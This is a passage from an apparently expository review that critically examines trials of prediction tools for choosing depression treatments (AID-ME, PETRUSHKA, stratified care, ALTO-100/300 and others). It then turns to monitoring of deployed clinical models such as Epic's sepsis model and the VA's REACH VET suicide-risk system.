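*Artificial Intelligence in Depression–Medication Enhancement (AID-ME)*, by Benrimoh, Whitmore and colleagues, tested the model as part of a larger software package from Aifred Health. The trial randomised 47 clinicians at nine sites in Canada and the United States, and patients joined their clinician's group. The software showed clinicians each patient's questionnaire results, guided them through the Canadian depression guideline, and displayed the model's predictions. Control clinicians received the questionnaire results and the same guideline training, but not the software. Neither the patients nor the people who rated their depression knew which group a patient was in, which is an advantage over the other two trials.

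The researchers ran out of money after delays during the COVID-19 pandemic and stopped the trial early. They analysed 61 of the 74 patients. In the software group, 12 of 42 patients (28.6%) reached remission, compared with none of 19 in the control group. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives a *p*-value of 0.012.

The result depends heavily on that zero. Keeping the software group at 12 of 42 and repeating the test with a few control remissions gives:

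| Control patients in remission | Remission rate | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 19 | 0% | 0.012 |
| 1 of 19 | 5% | 0.047 |
| 2 of 19 | 11% | 0.19 |
| 3 of 19 | 16% | 0.35 |

Benrimoh and colleagues would have expected about 10% of control patients to remit, based on earlier studies of similar patients. That is about two people, enough to make the result non-significant. If the true rate was 10%, there was about a 14% chance that none of the 19 control patients would remit. The researchers point out that the software would still have a 20-point advantage at that rate. But with two control remissions, the margin of error around the difference would be about 19 points either way.

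Even the original *p*-value is probably too low. Fisher's test treats all 61 patients as independent, but only 27 clinicians recruited patients, and patients with the same clinician may have similar outcomes because they receive similar care. Clinicians with the software also recruited far more patients, 53 compared with 21. The clinicians knew which group they were in, so those with the software may have recruited different kinds of patients or put more effort into treating them.

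The size of the effect is another reason for doubt. Patients in the software group improved by 7.1 points more on the MADRS, a 60-point scale. Antidepressants beat placebo by only about 2 points on the HAM-D, a slightly shorter scale. It would be surprising if better choices among these drugs and better management helped much more than the drugs themselves.

If the software did help, some or all of the benefit may have come from ongoing guideline support rather than the model's predictions. About two-thirds of clinicians in the software group looked at the predictions at the first visit, 7% at the second, and almost none after that. This was mostly as intended, because the model could advise only on initial treatment. Clinicians used the guideline module for longer, with 80% opening it at the second visit and 47% at the last.

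Benrimoh and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and want independent researchers to repeat the trial in a larger sample. Independence matters because many of the paper's authors worked for Aifred Health or owned shares in it.

### How the PETRUSHKA tool ranks drugs

The PETRUSHKA trial is much larger and its main result is harder to dismiss, but the tool again combines prediction with other kinds of help. Ostinelli, Jaquiery and colleagues (2025), in *Personalising Antidepressant Treatment for Unipolar Depression*, describe how it ranks up to 16 antidepressants:

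1. A model built on English general practice records predicts the patient's depression score after eight weeks on fluoxetine.
2. Another model, built on about 40,000 patients from 130 trials, predicts how much better or worse the patient would do on each of the other drugs.
3. Further models predict the patient's chance of stopping each drug and of having each of 30 side effects.
4. The patient chooses which side effects matter most to avoid.
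5. The software combines the predictions into one score for each drug. Effectiveness, stopping and side effects each count for a third, and the patient's preferences determine how much each side effect contributes to its third.
6. The patient and clinician see the three drugs with the highest scores and choose one together.

The tool is less personalised than this list might suggest. To predict whether a patient will stop a drug, for example, it estimates their chance of stopping fluoxetine and adjusts it by the average odds ratio for each other drug. If this ratio is 0.8, a patient with a 20% predicted chance of stopping fluoxetine would have a 17% chance of stopping the other drug, and a patient with a 40% chance would have a 35% chance. The tool would predict a lower chance of stopping the other drug for every patient. It predicts side effects in much the same way, with paroxetine as the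 usual reference drug.

A patient's characteristics can therefore change how the drugs rank on effectiveness, but not how they rank on stopping treatment or on any single side effect. The gaps between drugs on those outcomes are still larger for some patients than for others, which can slightly affect the overall ranking. The patient's preferences are the other main source of personalisation.

*Development and validation of a meta-learner* (Liu, Salanti and colleagues, 2022) reports the accuracy of the fluoxetine models. Predictions of whether patients would stop treatment used records from 187,757 patients and had an AUC of 0.60. Only 16,384 patients had usable depression scores, and predictions of those scores were wrong by an average of 4.5 points on the 27-point PHQ-9. The patient's starting score was by far the most important predictor.

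Liu and colleagues also left out each of ten English regions in turn and tested the models there. The average error for depression scores ranged from 4.2 to 4.7 points, so the model transferred well within England. But these errors are for predicting a patient's outcome on one drug, so they do not show whether the tool can predict who would do better on mirtazapine than on sertraline.

The project's 2019 protocol, *Personalise antidepressant treatment for unipolar depression*, planned external validation, but Ostinelli and colleagues describe only internal validation of the final set of models. In HCPLive's *PETRUSHKA Tool Improves Antidepressant Persistence in MDD, With Andrea Cipriani, MD, PhD*, Cipriani, who led the project, calls external validity "the big challenge" for prediction tools. A successful impact trial makes the lack of reported external validation less serious, but it would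 still be useful to know whether the predictions were accurate in Brazil and Canada.

### What happened in the PETRUSHKA trial

The researchers randomised 540 adults at 47 sites in Brazil, Canada and the UK, and included 493 in the main analysis. By week 8, 41 of the 241 patients in the tool group (17%) had stopped the drug their clinician first prescribed, compared with 69 of 252 (27%) in usual care (relative risk 0.62, confidence interval 0.44 to 0.88). About one more patient in every ten was still taking the drug in the tool group than in usual care.

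Staying on a drug is only an indirect sign of benefit. Cipriani argues in HCPLive's *PETRUSHKA Tool Improves Antidepressant Continuation, With Andrea Cipriani, MD, PhD* that two months of treatment suggests the drug is tolerable and potentially effective. But a patient who stays on a drug that isn't working also counts as a success, as in Hughes and colleagues' model of treatment stability. Depression and anxiety scores did not differ significantly between the groups at week 8.

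At week 24, the average PHQ-9 score was 7.1 in the tool group and 9.2 in usual care, an adjusted difference of 1.9 points. This would be a worthwhile gain, but the figures come from 129 patients in each group, fewer than half of those randomised. If the missing patients did equally well in both groups, the difference across all randomised patients would be about 0.9 points. The difference would disappear if the missing patients in the tool group scored about 1.8 points worse than those in usual care.

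Patients also knew whether they had used the tool, which could have influenced how they rated themselves. The trial's entry in the public trial registry ISRCTN (2022) lists an observer's HAM-D rating at week 24 as another outcome. *Antidepressant Treatment Personalized by Preference, Not Pharmacogenomics* (Psychiatric Times, 2026) reports better self-rated symptoms and quality of life at week 24, but no differences on the other secondary measures. The improvement in depression therefore seems to have appeared in patients' own ratings but not in observers' ratings.

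The same article reports that the tool seemed to help in primary care but not among patients treated by psychiatrists. It quotes Gregory Simon, who wrote an editorial on the trial, suggesting that psychiatrists' greater experience may leave less room for improvement. That is plausible, but the trial provides almost no evidence for it, because it included far too few specialist patients to show whether the tool works for psychiatrists. In primary care, 36 of 226 patients in the tool group stopped their drug, compared with 66 of 234 in usual care. Subtracting these from the totals leaves only 33 specialist patients, of whom five of 15 stopped with the tool and three of 18 without it.

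The trial also excluded many of the patients psychiatrists see. According to the registration, people could not take part if they had PTSD, an eating disorder, a substance use disorder or plans for suicide, or if two antidepressants had already failed in the current episode.

### How much of the benefit came from prediction?

Fewer people stopped because of side effects in the tool group (9%) than in usual care (16%), which accounted for about six of the ten percentage points in the main result. For each side effect, the tool ranks the drugs the same way for everyone. Asking patients which side effects they wanted to avoid may therefore have contributed more than predicting outcomes from their age, symptoms or medical history.

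The tool also changed which drugs clinicians prescribed overall. Psychiatric Times reports that patients in the tool group most often received mirtazapine, escitalopram or vortioxetine, while those in usual care most often received sertraline, citalopram or fluoxetine. If the first three drugs are easier for most people to stay on, a clinic could get some of the benefit by giving its doctors a default list of those drugs.

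Being involved in the decision might help too. Patients in the tool group chose from a shortlist and knew that a tool had matched the drugs to them, which could have made them more willing to put up with early side effects. Gratzer (2026), who writes a weekly review of psychiatric research, asks whether the trial's main lesson is the familiar one that patients do better when they have more say. Simon, in an editorial Gratzer quotes, also gives much of the credit to patient preference.

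The University of Oxford's *Digital tool that personalises antidepressant treatment significantly improves outcomes* describes the trial as the first to show that a mental health prediction tool works. The trial supports the narrower claim that using the whole package helped more patients stay on their first drug. Cipriani told HCPLive that the design could not separate the effects of better matching and shared decision-making, and that a much larger trial would be needed to do so. He plans to make the next trial double-blind.

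Gratzer quotes the researchers as saying they did not use a placebo tool the first time because they thought it would have to make random recommendations, which could harm patients. But the comparison tool could include the same questions about side effects and rank the drugs by their average results in trials. Every patient would then get a sensible shortlist, and patients and clinicians would not need to know whether the ranking also used the patient's other characteristics. If those characteristics accounted for half of the ten-point difference, such a trial would need about 2,000 patients for an 80% chance of detecting their effect.

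## Randomised trials of psychotherapy allocation and biomarker-matched treatment

As with PETRUSHKA, a psychotherapy trial can show that patients do better with an algorithm without showing that its predictions caused the improvement. In England, most people who seek help from the health service for depression or anxiety start with a low-intensity treatment such as guided self-help, and move on to a longer course of psychotherapy only if they still have symptoms. This system, called stepped care, lets a limited number of therapists reach many people, but some patients first go through a treatment that was unlikely to help them. Stratified care tries to avoid this by predicting who will do badly and offering those patients psychotherapy straight away.

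### Sending some patients straight to psychotherapy

In *Stratified Care vs Stepped Care for Depression*, Delgadillo, Ali and colleagues (2021) compared the two approaches in four services in northern England. They randomised 30 clinicians who assess new patients, so all of a clinician's patients followed the same approach. Every clinician entered the same types of patient information into a computer program, but only the 15 in the stratified group saw a recommendation, which they discussed with the patient. Other staff provided the treatment.

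The program based its recommendation on a lasso model, which estimated the patient's chance of recovery from ratings of depression, anxiety, everyday functioning and personality traits, plus employment status, race and ethnicity. It classified patients with a good outlook as standard cases and recommended low-intensity treatment (up to eight half-hour sessions). It classified those with a poor outlook as complex and recommended psychotherapy (up to 20 one-hour sessions). Patients with certain conditions, such as PTSD, went straight to psychotherapy under national guidelines, whatever the model predicted.

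The main outcome was improvement in depression, defined as a fall of at least six points on the PHQ-9 to a score below 10. The analysis of this outcome covered the 802 patients who started at 10 or above.

| | Stratified care | Stepped care |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the trial | 583 | 368 |
| Received high-intensity therapy | 57% | 29% |
| Average number of sessions | 7.1 | 5.8 |
| Depression improved, all patients | 52.3% | 45.1% |
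| Depression improved, standard cases | 58.3% | 48.3% |
| Depression improved, complex cases | 39.4% | 33.8% |

The odds ratio for improvement was 1.40 (confidence interval 1.04 to 1.87), so the true gain could plausibly be from about 1 to 15 percentage points. Anxiety did not differ significantly between the groups.

Stratified care cost an extra £104.50 per patient. It had a 50% chance of being cost-effective if the health service would pay £1,320 for each additional patient who improved, and a 90% chance at £3,050. The *Canadian Network for Mood and Anxiety Treatments (CANMAT) 2023 Update* describes both stepped and stratified care as effective and cost-effective.

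The two groups differed somewhat at the start. Clinicians with the recommendations completed their assessments faster and recruited many more patients, and those patients were more depressed and more often unemployed. Complex cases made up 27% of the stratified group and 18% of the stepped care group. This imbalance probably hid some of the benefit. If both groups had the same mix of standard and complex cases, the gap would widen from 7.2 to about 8.7 percentage points.

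However, the *p*-value of 0.03 may be a little too low. Delgadillo and colleagues treated patients as independent because a test for differences between clinicians was not significant (*p* = 0.11). With only 30 clinicians, such a test can easily miss a small difference. If differences between clinicians accounted for 2% of the variation in outcomes, the *p*-value would be about 0.07. The true share may be smaller, because these clinicians assessed the patients but did not treat them.

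### Better matching or more therapy?

Nearly twice as many patients had psychotherapy under stratified care, and that alone might explain the result. Delgadillo and colleagues raise this possibility themselves, noting that English services that give more of their patients intensive therapy tend to have better outcomes.

The stepped-care group gives a fair test of the model because its clinicians never saw the classification. There, 48% of standard cases improved, compared with 34% of complex cases, so the model identified patients with a worse outlook. But it classified most patients as standard, including most of those who did not improve. When used to predict whether a patient would improve, the model had a balanced accuracy of about 55%, close to the 54% that Chekroud's antipsychotic models achieved in new trials.

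Even an accurate forecast of this kind would be prognostic, and the program assumes that the people likely to do badly also gain the most from psychotherapy. The trial provides little support for that assumption. Delgadillo and colleagues had expected the benefit to come from complex cases, but it was significant only in standard cases, for whom the model recommended starting with the lighter treatment. This does not prove that complex cases benefit less, because only 65 of them were in stepped care and the two estimates are statistically compatible.

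Many standard cases in the stratified group still had psychotherapy because of the guideline rules, the clinician's judgement or a later step up in treatment. At least 172 of the 423 standard cases (41%) had it, even assuming that all 160 complex cases did. In stepped care the share was at most 35%.

The extra psychotherapy may not explain the whole gain either. An extra 28% of patients had psychotherapy and an extra 7% improved, so for psychotherapy to explain the gain, about one in four of those additional patients must have improved because they had it instead of guided self-help. That would be a large advantage. Some of the difference could be due to chance and some to timing. The researchers measured each patient's outcome at the last session, which on average came later in the stratified group and left more time for natural recovery.

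A trial could separate the effect of matching from the effect of extra therapy by offering psychotherapy to the same share of patients in both groups. The model would select those patients in one group, and a lottery would select them in the other. If matching accounted for half of the 7.2-point gain, the trial would need about 6,000 patients for an 80% chance of detecting its effect. A trial of that size is feasible in England, where services receive more than a million referrals a year.

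### When therapists follow the advice

*Precision Mental Health and Data-Informed Decision Support in Psychological Therapy* (Lutz, Schaffrath and colleagues, 2023) describes the Trier Treatment Navigator, a system in Trier, Germany, that advises therapists on how to conduct therapy. It finds the clinic's past patients who are most similar to a new patient and compares how they did when their therapists concentrated on solving problems, on motivation, or on a mixture of the two. The therapist sees which strategy did best and can choose whether to follow it for the first ten sessions.

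The comparison with past patients is not randomised. Therapists chose those patients' strategies, perhaps using motivational work with people who were reluctant to change, so a strategy can look worse because it was used for harder cases. Comparing patients with similar past patients reduces this bias only to the extent that the clinic recorded what guided the therapists' choices.

Lutz and colleagues tested the system in a trial of 538 patients, published in 2022. They randomised each pair of therapist and patient to have access to the system or not, so the same therapists worked both with and without it. This removes differences in therapist skill between the groups, although therapists may have applied what they learned from the system to patients treated without it.

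Patients whose therapists followed the recommended strategy did better by about 0.3 standard deviations than patients whose therapists did not. This effect is larger than many tests of treatment selection have found, but the therapists chose whether to follow the recommendation. They may have ignored it when a patient was in crisis or therapy was already going badly, and therapists who followed it may have been more engaged. Outcomes were related to therapists' attitudes to the feedback and their confidence in using it. Comparing the randomised groups would avoid this confounding, but the 2023 account gives no figure for the difference between them.

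The navigator also includes features unrelated to choosing a strategy. It plots symptoms at every session, warns the therapist when a patient falls behind the expected course, and offers worksheets and videos for common difficulties. According to Lutz and colleagues, more than 40 randomised trials support such progress feedback, with an average benefit of 0.14 to 0.15 standard deviations and somewhat more for patients who are doing badly.

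In an English trial with 2,233 patients, progress feedback helped about 8% more patients to improve reliably, at an extra cost of about £15 each. This is close to the gain from stratified care, at roughly a seventh of the cost, although the two trials defined improvement differently. A trial of a therapy recommender should therefore give its control group progress feedback too, because otherwise the effects of monitoring may be attributed to the recommender.

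Lutz and colleagues also summarise studies that tested therapy recommendations on existing data, as the Personalized Advantage Index studies did. The results, again given as the standardised difference *d*, depended heavily on which patients the researchers used for the test.

| Therapies compared | Patients used for the test | All patients | Strongest recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two treatments for PTSD | The same 317 used to build the model | 0.40 | Not given |
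| Cognitive behavioural or psychodynamic therapy | 413 held out from the same dataset | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| Cognitive behavioural or person-centred therapy for depression | 255 in routine care, with a model built on a trial | 0.21 | 0.38 |

Only the first of the three results for all patients was clearly significant. The results for the strongest recommendations look better, and a clinic could reasonably choose to use a model only when it predicts a large difference. But in the second study, the strongest recommendations covered half the patients, so for the overall figure to be 0.09, the other half must have done about 0.15 worse on the recommended therapy. If the model worked, its weak recommendations should have made little difference, so the gap between the two halves is probably partly noise.

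Lutz and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis by Nye and colleagues as confirming that personalisation improves the results of psychological therapy. But they caution that models may work less well than researchers expect on very different patients, and call for more trials that assign new patients by algorithm.

### ALTO-100 and a test of memory

Developers of a new drug can recruit trial patients with a particular biomarker, a measurement that is supposed to identify who will respond. The American company Alto Neuroscience has done this with ALTO-100, a drug intended to help the brain form new connections, using poor verbal memory as the marker. Alto Neuroscience (2024) describes a web-based test, lasting less than 20 minutes, in which patients try to recall lists of unrelated words. The company reasoned that this kind of memory depends on the hippocampus, where it expected the drug to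 act.

In an early study, depression improved significantly more in patients with the marker, poor memory, than in those without it, The Pharma Letter reported. But both groups took the drug, so poor memory might be only a prognostic marker.

The next trial enrolled 301 adults with depression at 34 American sites and compared ALTO-100 with placebo. The main outcome was the change in MADRS score over six weeks among patients with the marker. In October 2024, Alto Neuroscience announced that the drug had not worked better than placebo in these patients.

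Looking later for explanations, Alto Neuroscience (2024) reported that more patients than expected had not been taking their pills, a problem confined to those taking the study medication on its own. The main analysis had included 196 patients with the marker. Among the 61 who took the study medication alongside an existing antidepressant, ALTO-100 did better than placebo by 0.47 standard deviations. The company called this clinically meaningful, but with so few patients the margin of error is about 0.5 either way, and the result was not significant (*p* = 0.09).

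Among patients whose blood tests confirmed they had taken ALTO-100, those with the marker improved more than those without it. This comparison has the same weakness as the early study because it included nobody on placebo. The company says the marker was not associated with a larger placebo response, which counts against the idea that people with poor memory recover more regardless of treatment. But neither release gives the drug's advantage over placebo in patients without the marker, which is needed to judge whether the memory test selected the right people. The company dropped ALTO-100 for major depression but continued to test it in bipolar depression.

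### Why a marker trial needs patients without the marker

Suppose a company tests a drug only in patients who have the biomarker meant to predict response to it. The table shows four possibilities for the drug's benefit over placebo, using invented figures in MADRS points.

| What is true | Benefit with the marker | Benefit without the marker |
|---|---|---|
| The drug does not work | 0 | 0 |
| The drug works, but the marker selects the wrong patients | 0 | 4 |
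| The drug works equally well for everyone | 4 | 4 |
| The drug works only in patients with the marker | 4 | 0 |

The company's trial can estimate only the middle column. If it finds no benefit, the company may abandon a drug that would have helped other people. If it finds a benefit of 4 points, the company may market a test that nobody needs, and doctors may withhold the drug from patients who lack the marker. A large enough trial that randomised patients with and without the marker to the drug or placebo would also estimate the last column, making it possible to distinguish all four situations.

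Recruiting only patients with the marker still makes sense when researchers already have good evidence that the drug cannot help anyone else, or when the drug would expose others to serious harm. This design also needs fewer patients to show that the drug works in the selected group. In depression, there is no good evidence that memory tests or EEGs can identify patients whom a drug cannot help.

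### ALTO-300 and an EEG marker

Alto's trial of ALTO-300 includes patients with and without the marker, an EEG pattern. In Psychiatric Times' *Alto Neuroscience Presents Key Data, Study Findings on ALTO-300* (2024), the company's chief executive, Amit Etkin, says the purpose is to understand the difference between the two groups. Etkin expects the drug's label to mention the EEG, so that psychiatrists would record one before prescribing.

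Patients without the marker are especially important in testing ALTO-300 because the drug is agomelatine, an antidepressant already approved in Europe and Australia, though not in the United States. If agomelatine helps people with depression in general, it should beat placebo in patients with the EEG pattern even if the pattern is meaningless. In an earlier Alto Neuroscience study, patients with the pattern responded to the drug more often than those without it, but as with ALTO-100, that comparison alone cannot show that the marker predicts the drug's benefit.

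The current trial adds the drug or a placebo to an antidepressant that has not worked well enough, and measures the change in MADRS score after six weeks. Market Inference (2026) gives a target of about 320 patients, with about 200 in the final analysis who have the marker, which leaves at most about 120 without it.

These numbers are much better suited to testing the drug than the marker. If changes in MADRS score have a standard deviation of 10 points, the trial has about an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point benefit among patients with the marker. Even if the drug gave those patients a 4-point benefit and everyone else none, the trial would have only about a 40% chance of finding a significant difference in benefit between patients with and without the marker. It could therefore easily succeed on its main outcome without showing whether the EEG predicts who benefits from the drug.

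In February 2025, Alto Neuroscience announced a favourable interim analysis. Clinical Trials Arena reported that it included 87 patients with the marker, after a committee that did not know who was taking the drug had excluded some sites and patients. The analysis led to a recommendation to continue the trial and add nearly 50 more patients with the marker. This is encouraging, but we cannot tell from it how large the benefit was, and a very large one would not have required a bigger trial.

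The final results are late. The company first expected them in the first half of 2025. In its annual results, Alto Neuroscience (2026) expected them in mid-2026, but by August 2026 the date had moved to the first half of 2027, according to Quartr's *Alto Neuroscience (ANRO) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026).

### Randomising the use of a scan or EEG

Researchers can also randomise whether a marker guides treatment. DeBattista, Kinrys and colleagues (2011) did this in *The use of referenced-EEG (rEEG) in assisting medication selection for the treatment of depression*. In one group, doctors chose drugs by comparing the patient's EEG with a database of earlier patients whose drug responses were known. In the other, they followed a sequence of treatments based on STAR*D. Among 89 patients, self-rated depression improved more with EEG guidance. This result is ambiguous in the same way as the one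 for stratified care, because the EEG may simply have led doctors to prescribe a more effective mix of drugs overall.

The British BRIGhTMIND trial used brain scans to guide magnetic stimulation in 255 people whose depression had resisted treatment. Morriss, Briley and colleagues (2024) report it in *Connectivity-guided intermittent theta burst versus repetitive transcranial magnetic stimulation for treatment-resistant depression*. For half the patients, researchers chose where to stimulate based on the connections between two regions of that person's brain. The other half received stimulation at a standard point. Both groups improved, and their scores on the HAM-D depression scale differed by 0.3 points over 26 weeks. The confidence interval ran from 1.9 points in favour of the personalised target to 1.2 points against it, so a large advantage for personalised targeting is unlikely.

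The groups also received different patterns of magnetic pulses, so in principle a better target could have made up for a less effective pattern. Using the same pattern in both groups would have isolated the effect of the scan.

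## Monitoring of clinical prediction systems already in use

A clinic may use a model for years after the last trial has ended. Few psychiatric treatment-response models are in routine use, so most of the evidence on how deployed models behave comes from other prediction tasks. Researchers have most closely studied models that predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages organs. The nearest psychiatric example is a system that the US Department of Veterans Affairs uses to find patients at high risk of suicide.

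### The Epic sepsis model

In 2018 Epic Systems, a leading American supplier of electronic health records, released a model that estimates each hospital patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and can alert staff when the risk is high. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested a widely used proprietary sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine and found an AUC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays in which sepsis occurred (67%). It still raised alerts in 6,971 stays, 18% of the total, and only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. The alerts identified 183 patients with sepsis whom clinicians had not treated promptly, or one for every 38 patients flagged.

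Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reported that Epic disputed the findings. Much of the gap came from differing definitions of sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotics as a predictor, so it could score well by detecting that a doctor already suspected an infection, which is a form of data leakage.

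Kamran and colleagues tested how the timing of a sepsis model's scores affected its measured accuracy in about 77,000 Michigan patients, according to University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). The AUC was 0.87 using scores from the whole hospital stay, but 0.62 using only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. Using only scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture, when an alert would have been most useful, the AUC was 0.53, barely better than guessing.

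In another study, the Epic sepsis model's AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) pooled the outside tests of this model and four others from Epic in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*.

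| What the model predicts | AUC reported by Epic | Pooled AUC in outside tests |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis (original version) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |
| Sudden deterioration | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Death (end-of-life care index) | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

The deterioration model performed about as well as Epic had reported, so a large drop in performance isn't inevitable. Patient mix may explain part of the drop for the end-of-life index, because two of its three outside tests included only people with cancer. The third covered adults aged 65 and over, and the AUC was 0.82.

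### The updated sepsis model

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using data from their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems that had made this adjustment. The new version's AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, in line with Epic's own figures, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. The new version's AUC stayed at 0.80 or above when the analysis included only scores from before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis. More than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original model in August 2025.

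The new version still needs local checks. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system had to set the alert threshold at a score of 14 and another at 37. A hospital that copied another's threshold could therefore miss many cases or raise far too many alerts. At these settings, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

Its accuracy also depends on what researchers count as one prediction. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the unadjusted version on 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area. When they used each patient's highest score, the AUC was 0.86, with six false alerts for every true one. When they instead checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours of each score, the AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. The hourly figures are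 closer to what a nurse experiences on the ward.

Wong and colleagues recommend silencing repeat alerts for a few hours to reduce the burden on staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence, the AUC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alarms suppressed later, correct ones. A hospital's alert settings can therefore cancel out the gain from a better model.

### How many hospitals check their models

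A hospital can discover problems like these only by testing the model on its own patients. In a survey by Nong and colleagues, which Healthcare Dive reported in January 2025, 65% of US hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had checked accuracy on their own data (about 40% of all hospitals) and 44% had checked for bias (about 29% of all hospitals). Use rose from 66% of hospitals in 2023 to 71% in 2024, according to the US government's health technology office (ASTP, 2025).

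Hospitals with high profit margins and those that built their own models were more likely to check their predictive models for accuracy and bias. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*, 54% of the hospitals used models they had built themselves, nearly four in five used models from their records supplier, and 24% used only their supplier's models. The hospitals with the least expertise may therefore depend most on a supplier's figures.

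These surveys don't show how good the checks were. The American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals' Predictive AI Gap* (2025) notes that the depth of the checks varies. A hospital could test the original sepsis model on scores from the whole stay, find an AUC of 0.87, and truthfully report a local evaluation without ever learning that the early scores were almost useless.

### Suicide risk among US veterans

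The Veterans Affairs system, REACH VET, ranks patients each month by their predicted risk of suicide, using 61 variables such as diagnoses, medication, earlier suicide attempts and recent hospital care. It flags the top 0.1% at each facility. A coordinator then tells each flagged patient's clinician, who reviews the treatment plan and contacts the patient.

*Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET* (Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk, 2025) tested the suicide-risk model on five months of records from 2018. In an average month, 179 of about 6.3 million patients died by suicide, including three or four of the 6,276 patients the model flagged. Flagged patients had 19 times the risk of other patients, but about 98% of the suicides occurred outside the flagged group. This is partly because so few patients were flagged and suicide is so rare. Even if every suicide had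 been in the flagged group, 97% of that group would not have died by suicide that month. The model did better on suicide attempts and deaths combined, which affected 5.2% of flagged patients.

To test whether the programme helped, McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*, compared the six months before and after patients entered the flagged group. They also applied the model to records from before the programme began and included patients just below the cut-off in both periods. The table shows the change in the share of patients with a documented suicide attempt, in percentage points.

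| | Top 0.1% of risk | Next 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| Before the programme (2014–2015) | −7 | −3 |
| During the programme (2017–2018) | −10 | −4 |

In a simple before-and-after comparison, attempts fell by ten points with the programme, but they also fell by seven points in similar patients when there was no programme. Patients often enter the top group just after a crisis, and many improve whatever anyone does. After allowing for this improvement and for the trend in patients below the cut-off, a fall of two points remains.

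McCarthy and colleagues emphasise a larger figure of five points, which they got after adjusting for age and sex. Such a large change from the adjustment is surprising, because the groups differed little in either. The programme probably reduced attempts, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

Neither this evaluation nor a longer one found an effect on deaths. In *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans*, Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025) followed patients for up to two years. The hazard ratio, which compares suicide rates with and without the programme, was 0.92 at 24 months (confidence interval 0.68 to 1.24). The true effect could be anything from about a third fewer suicides to about a quarter more. The researchers estimate that detecting a 10% difference over a year would require about 1.4 million patients.

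### Drift

A model that works at launch can become less accurate as its patients and data change, which researchers call drift. This is the same distribution shift that occurs between clinics, but over time in one place. In 2020, the arrival of COVID-19 caused a spike in sepsis alerts at 24 hospitals, according to Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike in sepsis alerts*.

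Smaller changes can also affect a model. The original veterans' model used data from 2009 to 2011 and launched nationally in 2017, but American hospitals switched to a new set of diagnosis codes in 2015. If new codes don't match the old ones exactly, a model receives different information about the same kind of patient. A treatment-response model would have a similar problem if a new antidepressant became popular, because the data used to develop it would include no patients who took that drug.

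Staff can detect some drift before outcomes are known by counting alerts and missing values. Counting alerts works for the sepsis model, which raises more alerts when scores rise, but works less well for REACH VET, which flags the top 0.1% of patients however much the scores change.

Outcome data can be ambiguous as well. When researchers developed the veterans' model, the top group died by suicide at about 30 times the average rate. In 2018, the top group's rate was 19 times that of other patients. The fall could be due to drift, suicides the programme prevented, or chance, since the confidence interval for the later figure runs from 12 to 31.

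### When a useful model looks worse

A model that helps patients can appear less accurate because it has changed the outcomes researchers use to judge it. Suppose a model correctly predicts a 50% risk of relapse for 200 patients and a 10% risk for another 800. Without extra care, 100 of the first group and 80 of the second relapse, and the AUC is 0.72. If the clinic instead phones the high-risk patients every week and this cuts their risk to 20%, total relapses fall from 180 to 120. But the AUC falls to 0.58, and the predicted risk of 50% looks much too high.

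If the clinic retrains the model on these new outcomes, the model will predict a risk of only 20% for the high-risk patients. The clinic might then stop phoning them, and their risk would return to 50%.

The second version of REACH VET could have this problem. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients*, the developers used records from 2016 to 2019, and for most of that time the first version was already directing extra care to some patients. The bias is probably small if the programme had little effect on deaths. *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025) reports that the new version, in use since June 2025, adds military sexual trauma and violence by a partner as risk factors and drops race and ethnicity.

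Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that low accuracy after deployment, as in the 2021 sepsis study, might sometimes be a sign of benefit. Such a benefit can't explain why the sepsis model's AUC fell from 0.87 to 0.53 in the same patients when researchers left out the later scores.

### When a harmful model looks accurate

The opposite error is more dangerous. Van Amsterdam and colleagues describe a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer people with terminal cancer. It uses a survival model to reserve the treatment for the patients likely to live longest, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. The hospital therefore withholds the treatment from the patients it would have helped most, and when they die sooner, the model's predictions look even better.

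The same thing could happen in psychiatry. Suppose a clinic gives psychotherapy to 1,000 patients with depression, half of whom have been ill for years. With therapy, 30% of the long-term group and 50% of the others recover. Without it, 10% of the long-term group and 45% of the others would recover. The clinic then loses half its therapists and uses a model that predicts recovery to decide who gets the remaining 500 places.

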